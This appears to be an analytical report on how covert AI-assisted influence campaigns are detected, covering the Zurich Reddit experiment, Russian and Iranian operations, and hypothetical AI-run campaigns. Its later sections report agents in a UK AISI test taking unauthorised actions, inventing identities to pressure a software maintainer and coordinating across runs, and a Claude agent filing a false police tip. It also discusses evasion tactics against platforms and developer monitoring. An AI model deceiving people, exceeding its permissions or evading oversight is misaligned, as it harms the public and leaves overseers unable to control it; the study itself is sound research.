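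Chong Ja Ian, the political scientist in Singapore, added that somebody might have quietly stopped some attempts to influence the midterms, and that people who have been targets "have an incentive not to publicise such information". An official who forwarded a fake document, for example, might not want to report it. Campaigns aimed at a few powerful people would be especially likely to go unreported, because the best witnesses would also have the most to lose by talking.

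The selection effect that worries sceptics is possible, but the 24 cases don't show that carelessness caused it. A mistake was the known lead in only one of them. Sneer Review and the Burke Institute were discovered through activity that their campaigns needed, so a more careful operator using the same method might also have been caught. The lead is unclear in 15 cases, and some of the tips may have resulted from a mistake, so the role of carelessness remains uncertain.

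Exposed operators may also be careless because getting caught has little effect on them. An operator who loses a ChatGPT account can often open another or switch to a different model. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, kept publishing after repeated exposure. If exposure matters so little, even competent operators have little reason to spend hours on concealment, and uncaught campaigns may often be careless too. The exposed cases would then be more representative than sceptics think. Operators could also become more careful quickly if exposure had more serious consequences.

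Many operators who are careful in one area will be careless in another, so it doesn't make sense to sort them simply into careful and careless ones. The Emirati operator and the team behind Data Center Bandwagon both tried to hide from outsiders but revealed a lot to the AI developer. To escape every investigator, an operator has to be careful with the AI developer, the platforms, the payments and the staff.

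This argument is weaker when an operator can remove one of the observers. Operators can avoid having to hide from an AI developer by running an open-weight model, and can avoid having to trust staff by working alone. The published cases are least informative about operators who do both.

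## Careful campaigns that ran for months or years

A few cases became public without being detected, or only after several years, and these give some idea of what investigators ordinarily miss. The most useful is an academic experiment, because the researchers eventually told their targets about it.

### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used language models to write some of the arguments.

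Their unreviewed draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automated process. A program discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

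For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The account then posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it would not look suspiciously fast.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models with personal information | 18% |
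| Models without it | 17% |
| Fine-tuned model | 9% |
| People | 3% |

These rates come from only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers left out any that were later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unpleasant discussion, the true rates could be lower. The gap between the models and people is still large, and personal information seems to have added very little.

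The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total number of comments as 1,783, but the archive Reddit later allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532.

### What Reddit caught

The researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). People with shadow-banned accounts can keep posting, but nobody else sees what they write. The other 13 accounts published about 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be their combined output, because at ten comments a day each, they would have passed the experiment's total in about two weeks. Each account therefore posted roughly once a day, in a forum that received about 7,000 posts.

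The forum's moderators learned of the 13 accounts only when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and waited for its answer before telling members on 26 April, in a post by the CMV Mod Team (2025), *META*. The accounts were still active that day, and the moderators had not yet asked Reddit to remove them.

Reddit removed 21 of the accounts, or 62%, but apparently didn't discover the experiment. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers notified Reddit only afterwards. The moderators said that Reddit had removed the accounts for violating its terms of service, a reason too broad to show how it detected them. Ordinary spam detection seems more likely than recognition of AI text, because the surviving accounts posted the same kind of text for months.

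An operator who expects such losses can open three times as many accounts as the campaign needs and use the ones that remain. This works only if the platform removes accounts one by one without looking for others in the same group. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit, if it could detect the accounts during the study, banned them only after the moderators complained. Perhaps nobody at Reddit had linked the accounts to one another.

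The survival of all 13 accounts is weaker evidence than it looks. If each had faced a 10% chance of removal after the first two weeks, there would still have been a 25% chance that all of them survived.

OpenAI and Anthropic might also have noticed the campaign, because the team used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside Meta's open-weight Llama. No published account says that either company did. A request for a polite counter-argument about teachers' pay would hardly have stood out, and the researchers could truthfully describe their project as academic research. They also falsely told the models that the Reddit users had consented, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

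### What the members noticed

The draft reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. Taken literally, that claim covers more than a thousand discussions, and the researchers had an interest in its being true. Members may also have kept their suspicions to themselves, since the forum's Rule 3 restricts accusations against other users. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule would not apply to discussion of the fake accounts under that post. Still, the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, so any private reports from members had evidently not exposed it.

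Members had few reasons to suspect a single comment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a comment in which one account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, giving his age at the time and including a "lol". Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The comments look more distinctive as a group than individually. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found that 43% of the comments in the released archive claimed a personal identity, 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or studies. Half were between 200 and 256 words long. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority.

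Jaidka and Ahmed call this pattern the agents' "discursive signature", but it might not have worked as a detector. They started with a list of the accounts, and they compared the comments with human ones from other studies instead of from the same discussions. The forum's rules, which require direct replies to challenge the original post, partly explain why 93% of the comments expressed disagreement. More varied prompts could also have changed the length and style of the comments with almost no extra effort.

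### How well people spot AI participants

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular kind of young internet user, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Without those instructions, they chose it only 36% of the time, so how carefully the operator writes the persona matters a great deal.

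AI accounts may be no easier to recognize on social media. For *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner put people and AI personas into discussions on a server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. The participants knew that some of the others were bots, but they classified the other users correctly only 42% of the time. The readers who judged the fine-tuned models' tweets for Dawkins and colleagues did slightly better and were right 54% of the time.

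People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing can do far better than this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, recruited five such people to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated, and their majority vote was wrong about one. Articles contain much more evidence than comments do, but the result makes it hard to claim that AI writing is indistinguishable from human writing.

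A large forum probably has some readers like these, and a campaign needs to fool all of them. If 100 people read a comment and each has a 1% chance of recognising it and objecting, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them objects. But other readers, who can't tell either, then have to decide whether to believe the objection, and unfounded accusations against real people make that harder.

Platforms have had mixed results in similar tests. For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic and colleagues tried to publish a harmless post from a bot on eight large platforms and eventually succeeded on all of them, although Meta's platforms took several attempts. In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), many of an AI agent's first comments on YouTube disappeared. The agent's account was openly labelled as an AI and its comments included links, so YouTube probably treated them as spam.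 A covert operator would have avoided at least the label.

### What the experiment did not test

The Zurich researchers had an easier task than most political campaigners. People on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them and usually read the answers, so a new account needs no followers. The experiment also had no common message. The archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, on subjects as different as public transport and Costco's chicken. Software that looks for accounts with the same targets or opinions would have found little to connect these accounts.

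The Zurich team only had to avoid attention for four months. A campaign to change an election result or discredit a politician has to keep returning to the same subject, and it may also have a client who wants reports and staff who can leak them.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small team can place persuasive comments in a large, moderated forum without being found. It also puts a rough upper limit on the risk in the exposure-per-post model, since a 1 in 500 risk per comment would have exposed the team about 95% of the time. It is much weaker evidence about a coordinated campaign. Reddit has since said it is increasing its efforts to verify that users are human, so the same accounts might not last as long today, although today's models are much better than GPT-4o.

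### Secondary Infektion

The best-documented long, careful campaign did not use language models. Graphika's *Secondary Infektion* (2020) describes a Russian operation that ran from early 2014 to early 2020 and published more than 2,500 items in seven languages on over 300 websites and platforms. Many of its stories used forged documents to attack Ukraine, NATO and critics of the Russian government.

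The operators typically created an account, posted one item and never used the account again. This left investigators without most of the evidence they use to link accounts, such as a posting schedule, a circle of friends and habitual hashtags. If a platform removed the account, the operators lost nothing, and investigators had no obvious next account to examine.

They were also slow, averaging slightly more than one item a day over six years, compared with roughly 15 comments a day in the Zurich experiment.

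In May 2019, more than five years after the campaign began, Facebook removed 16 accounts and shared information about them with researchers at the Atlantic Council. The researchers found the same stories on other sites, and saw that the operators kept using similar forgeries, moving stories between websites by similar routes and making similar mistakes in English. Using each account only once had protected the campaign from analysis of its accounts, but researchers could still trace it through its stories once they had a few examples. Graphika still could not determine which Russian organisation was responsible.

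Almost nobody read the material. An hour-old account has no followers, and a reader who checks the author's history finds no reason to trust the author.

The operators' one major success came from genuine documents. In October 2019 an account on Reddit posted confidential papers about trade talks between Britain and the United States. The papers attracted little attention until 27 November, two weeks before a general election, when the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn presented them at a press conference. On 6 December Reddit connected the leak to Secondary Infektion and banned 61 accounts.

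### Whether secrecy always costs reach

Secondary Infektion suggests that building an audience makes an operation easier to detect. The operator has to keep the same accounts, repeat a message and collect followers, which gives investigators something to compare. The Zurich accounts were exposed to some of that risk because they kept the same names for months. Together they earned more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, which made them look more like established members.

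Operators who build their own audience face this trade-off, but they can avoid much of it by using someone else's, as Corbyn's press conference showed. One account with no followers was enough because a politician and the press publicized its material. The operators of Bogus Bylines similarly relied on editors, and those of Dark Clark on local staff.

Relying on someone else's audience also carries risks. When a politician uses a document, for example, hundreds of reporters have a reason to ask where it came from. Reddit acted nine days after Corbyn's press conference, although the papers had been on its site since October. Wide reach still tends to expose an operation, but only after the story has spread. If an operator needs a story to circulate for two weeks before a vote, exposure in the third week does fairly little harm to the operation.

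Some operators have tried to remove the evidence of their campaigns. The Iranian campaign whose false World Cup story Reuters briefly reported was part of a network that the Citizen Lab named "Endless Mayfly". The Citizen Lab exposed the network in 2019, about three years after its first known activity. The network's operators published fake articles on copies of real news sites. Once a story had spread, they deleted the article and redirected its address to the real site. The Citizen Lab could still reconstruct much of the campaign from archived pages and from people's posts about the articles.

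An operator could also target so few people that reach hardly matters, or look for places like r/changemyview where strangers will read posts from a new account. The trade-off between secrecy and reach is therefore a strong tendency for campaigns that depend on their own accounts, but a much weaker one for others, such as a campaign that needs only one convincing forgery and a well-known person to believe it.

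Language models probably weaken the trade-off a little. A model could keep writing unrelated small talk for several hundred accounts, so that each had its own history, but it could not give them followers.

### Why there are so few cases

The Zurich experiment settled a question that could not be settled by studying caught campaigns, but researchers are unlikely to repeat it. Members had not consented, and the forum bans undisclosed AI content. The accounts posed as trauma survivors and profiled the people they argued with. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people,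 a trust the forum depends on.

The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators also objected that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. They considered the experiment unnecessary because OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

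The researchers replied that people who know about a persuasion attempt behave differently, and that real manipulators would not ask for consent. Their argument is reasonable for detection in particular, because a downloaded copy cannot show whether members or Reddit would notice the manipulation. But they had not set out to measure detection, and the deception would have been easier to defend if they had. The university judged the risks minimal and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The team later apologised and agreed not to publish.

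That leaves one sizeable field experiment in which the truth was known throughout, and a handful of campaigns that came to light after years. The experiment went undetected, but a single miss is consistent with a wide range of detection rates. If Reddit caught 80% of such efforts, it would still miss one in five. Investigators eventually caught Secondary Infektion and Endless Mayfly, but both cases show that a campaign can run for three to five years before anyone exposes it publicly, even when its operators publish regularly.

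A platform could produce better evidence by letting an outside team run harmless accounts without warning its detection staff, then counting how many the staff found. The test would still deceive members unless it took place among volunteers, which would make it less realistic. The moderators of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who explain their plans first.

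## Campaigns run by an AI instead of people

People chose the aim of every campaign described so far, no matter how much of the work they gave to a model. An AI would be running a campaign itself if no human team was using it as a tool and it either chose the aim or decided on its own to use covert influence to complete some other task. As of late October 2026, nobody had publicly documented such a campaign.

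The absence of known cases is only modest evidence that no AI has run a campaign on its own, because investigators look for people. They try to trace each campaign to a government, a company or a party, and would probably list one run by an AI alone as unattributed. Some exposed campaigns, such as the Kenyan tweets, still have no identified operator. There is no sign that an AI chose to run any of them, but investigators weren't looking for that possibility.

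### How much operators already delegate

By early 2025, a commercial service was using a model to make many of its daily decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post. According to The Hacker News (2025), the operator's software kept a structured record of each persona's traits, past activity and themes. It also instructed the accounts to respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots.

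The service ran at least four campaigns. Its accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticised European regulation and supported political figures in Kenya. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. No post went viral, but the operator seemed to value lasting contact over sudden popularity. Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were.

Delegating these decisions to Claude gave Anthropic more evidence. If each of 100 accounts considered 20 posts a day, Claude would make 2,000 decisions a day about how a fake person should react. Anthropic found the service with the help of classifiers and tools that analyse large numbers of conversations for patterns of misuse. Neither method depends on whether a person or an AI chose the campaign's aims.

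The users linked to the People's Mojahedin shared an agent called "Viktor" that needed even less supervision. An agent is a program in which a model operates software and completes tasks by itself. Viktor kept long-term memory files for each workspace, with approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Anthropic found that these files let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. One user loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the memory as "strategic base data" for the others.

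People remained in charge, however. A committee approved the material, and managers reviewed it after correctors did. The agent's output also showed which movement it supported, because it replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the movement's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". An AI pursuing its own aim would also have to repeat its message, but investigators would probably attribute the message to whichever human group already held that view.

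The most autonomous campaigns so far became public in September 2026. According to a New York Times investigation, republished in The Indian Express as *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, Iran, China and two Israeli companies built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and quickly filled them with false posts about politics. People launched these campaigns and, in most cases, switched off the models' safeguards.

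The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers, so agents may be able to build at least some audience of their own. It is unclear how many of the followers were genuine or attentive, and the officials who described the campaign were anonymous. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), another republished version of the same investigation, describes the agents' campaigns as crude.

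Maor Sellek, co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed control of them to agents, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*. He said only about 1,000 worked and the agents' comments had little success. He described the work as defensive research. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* reported that some of the accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. That fits an experiment better than a campaign for one side, though a company demonstrating its abilities to clients might do the same.

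Campaigns run by an AI may still be unusual. Two Six Technologies, a company that sells analysis of online manipulation, found that Russian and Chinese fake accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts on X throughout, and the company concluded that neither was using AI agents much to create new accounts. But it could count only the accounts it had recognised as fake, so its figures would leave out any agent-run accounts it mistook for real ones.

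### What models manage without direction

Anthropic tests whether its models could run an influence campaign with little human help. The tests include a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the released model refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". The released version refused. According to an unofficial summary, *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Claude Mythos Preview, tested earlier, needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not effectively manage a network of personas, coordinate the delivery of content or deceive people on a large scale by itself.

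These results seem to conflict with the US officials' claim that agents handled every stage of the recent campaigns, but the two may be based on different standards. An agent can open an account, post and reply without doing any of it well, whereas the Mythos Preview test had 70 success criteria per scenario. Software can also compensate for a model's weaknesses, as the 2025 service did by storing its personas' histories outside the model.

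### The British test

The clearest public example of an AI choosing this sort of deception comes from a security test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 using seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but they had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

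In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of its attempt to complete the task.

The agent was trying to change a piece of software, not anyone's politics, so this was not an influence operation. But human operators also invent supporters to pressure decision-makers. An agent with an ordinary assignment, such as winning public support for a new railway, could conceivably do the same and so run a covert campaign that nobody had ordered.

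AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Agents in separate runs thus coordinated without anyone arranging it. They also left the evidence in public, which a careful human operator would have avoided.

The test has important limits. Most of the unauthorised actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but it also took unauthorised actions in other runs where it had everything it needed. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

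### Which traces would remain

An AI could leave many of the same traces as a human team, but not those that come from working for other people. Detection also depends heavily on whether the AI runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can examine what it does.

| Source of evidence | AI on its developer's servers | AI running elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to superiors | No superiors, but the developer can read its plans and notes | Any notes stay on the machine it uses |
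| Pay, hiring and staff who leak | None, unless it hires people | None, unless it hires people |
| Working hours and foreign idiom | Mostly absent | Mostly absent |
| Accounts and connection data | Still visible to platforms | Still visible to platforms |
| Coordination between accounts | Still present, though varied writing hides some of it | Still present, though varied writing hides some of it |
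| Distribution | Still needs followers, sellers of engagement or editors | Still needs followers, sellers of engagement or editors |
| Developer's records | Potentially complete | None |
| Computing costs | Hard to notice among the developer's other work | A bill or a machine that belongs to somebody |
| Similar outputs | The developer can match the exact text | The style may reveal the model but not who runs it |

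If an AI ran a campaign instead of people, investigators would lose more of their evidence for attribution than of the leads that first alert them to a campaign. In ten of the 24 cases compared earlier, the main evidence of who was responsible came from people who described their work or employer, or whose language gave them away. An AI with no employer or native country would leave no such evidence. None of these disclosures was the known lead in its case, so losing them might make little difference to whether investigators noticed the campaign.

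To show that an AI had acted alone, investigators would need to establish that nobody had instructed it. AISI could do this because it had the prompts and the complete transcripts. An outside researcher who found the same false identities on a public website would reasonably have suspected a human hacker.

An AI might also reintroduce some human traces by hiring people. According to 24 Chasa, OpenAI called Dark Clark, the Russian campaign with a research centre in Latin America, the most complex attempt to create and run a covert identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years. An AI might also use local researchers, but it would have to pay them, and any of them could later talk to a reporter.

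The traces that come with the campaign itself would change less, because an AI still needs accounts that keep supporting the same cause.

An AI could buy engagement, as human operators do. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, has tested since 2019 whether platforms detect and remove purchased engagement. Its sixth annual evaluation found that services selling engagement were still widely available. However, an AI buyer would have to deal with a seller and make a payment.

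### An AI on its developer's servers

In principle, a campaign run by an AI is easier to investigate than one run by people. The AI's inputs, outputs and actions pass through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can search them for text that appeared online. The developer can also stop the AI directly, whereas a banned human operator may move to a competitor.

The records are useful only if somebody examines them in time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude had to carry out sample actions on randomly chosen websites. According to the Israeli news site ynet, on 18 July 2026 Claude reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used a form to tell the police that it remembered seeing someone who matched the suspect's description. The page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic did not discover the false tip until late September, and it informed the police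 on 7 October.

The tip had no political purpose, and it never reached detectives because the police system had classified it as spam. Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts and giving out personal information but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. The developer had access to its own records but took ten weeks to notice that its model had given false information to the police. A campaign of plausible political comments would probably be harder to detect.

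AISI detected the problem much faster. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then found the other incidents by scanning the transcripts automatically and having experts read them. But AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and the alert came from general security monitoring. An agent that only posted comments on an ordinary website might not have triggered an alert.

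Computing costs would probably do little to expose a campaign run by an AI. A large developer runs so many experiments and serves so many customers that the computing needed to write a few hundred comments would not stand out. A capable AI might also try to avoid its developer's monitoring, so the developer could not assume its records would reveal every campaign.

### An AI running elsewhere

If the AI uses a downloaded open-weight model, the model's developer has no records to search. But the model still has to run on a computer that somebody owns or rents. A person may have started the agent for another purpose without knowing what it went on to do. Investigators could perhaps find that person through a hosting company's payment records, but they would first need a reason to ask for them.

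A recent hacking case gives a rough idea of how much the computing might cost. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 commercial websites and broke into more than 100. The hacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long, and the agents did most of the remaining work. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the attacks, estimated that the AI services cost about $5,000 in total.

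A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so a hundred would take 2,300 hours. That is roughly $2.20 an hour, or less counting the failed attempts. If a fake account needs 15 minutes of similar work a day, a thousand accounts would cost about $540 a day, and 13 accounts, the number that survived in the Zurich experiment, would cost about $7. These figures are very approximate because running a social media account is a different job from hacking, but they suggest that a hosting company would have little chance of noticing a small campaign from the size of its bill.

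Fagerland found the hacker by searching the internet for copies of Cairn, a platform for running agents, that users had accidentally left open to outsiders. This avoidable mistake let him watch what the agents were doing. An AI that set up its own servers could make the same mistake, but it could also check its settings more consistently than a busy person would.

Similar writing is also weaker evidence when the model's developer has no records of its use. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so two accounts that sound alike because the same model wrote their posts may still belong to different people. Similar writing is most useful as evidence while few genuine users write with the same model.

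### Swarms and simulated societies

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that groups of AI agents could be much harder to detect than earlier bot networks. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Their article, published in *Science* in 2026, is a policy argument, not an experiment, and they describe the harms they predict as conditional.

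Most of the swarms Schroeder and colleagues have in mind would serve a human adversary, but they also consider agents that form loosely governed "societies" with their own norms and division of labour. They cite simulations by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions without central instructions, and a committed minority could lead a group to adopt a new one. If agents coordinated a campaign this way, there might be no orders for investigators to trace back to a source.

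The simulations make unplanned coordination more believable, and the agents in AISI's test did something similar on the real internet. Neither case was as difficult as keeping hundreds of accounts active for months while a platform tried to remove them.

Defenders can use simulations too. Schroeder and colleagues recommend releasing artificial swarms into a copy of a platform's network to find out which detectors work, since defenders can't see how a real swarm makes its decisions. But the results also depend on how realistically the simulation represents ordinary users. If the simulated users all sound alike, as they did in the simulated Telegram run by AI agents, a detector that works on a real platform may look useless.

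Schroeder and colleagues also think that a swarm with enough feedback could run millions of small experiments and copy whatever worked best. But reliable experiments need many viewers. Suppose one version of a message gets a response from 2% of viewers and another from 3%. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, needs about 3,800 views of each version. If a typical post gets 20 views, the swarm would have to publish each version about 190 times. It would learn faster with a large audience, but attracting one is a campaign's hardest problem.

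### Whether an AI would be harder to catch

An AI has no staff to pay and no client who counts comments every quarter, so it could work slowly, for example by having an account chat about football for two years before mentioning politics. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told The New York Times that agent-led campaigns would probably become more common, and that agents could "blend in and look more like a human user".

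Having no staff who might leak could help a slow campaign considerably. In the earlier example of 2,000 posts published at one a day, a 10% annual risk of a leak cut the chance of escaping detection from 82% to 46%. An AI working alone would keep the 82% chance however slowly it posted. But if it ran on its developer's servers, somebody might check the records. If that risk was also 10% a year, slow posting would be as dangerous for the AI as for the human team.

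Waiting has other disadvantages. Developers replace their models, so an AI that waits would need to carry its plans over to a new version or leave instructions that somebody else might find. Researchers can also check old posts later with better detectors. And an AI can't take full advantage of both waiting and rapid experiments, because the experiments require many more posts.

Current AI agents also make mistakes. The false tip in Philadelphia referred to a description that didn't exist, and the agents in AISI's test publicly advertised their cooperation. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes. It would be unwise for detection to depend on these errors, or on human operators always pasting their reports into ChatGPT.

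Defenders can also use AI. It should help most when the AI running the campaign is on its developer's servers, where defenders can see its instructions and actions as well as its posts. On a social platform, false alarms would remain a problem even with a better detector.

Finally, an AI-run campaign still has to persuade people. Schroeder and colleagues note that just 1% of users saw 70% of the Twitter content from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI can overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run campaigns. Even if it can, cheaper and faster posts would not necessarily reach more people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) also considers it an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion.

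The software maintainer in AISI's test could judge the code itself, however many supporters it seemed to have, and a suspicious member of the public could open the code safely in an isolated environment. But a voter who reads 20 comments about a politician's private conduct often has no comparable way to check the claim, and may take the number of people repeating it as evidence.
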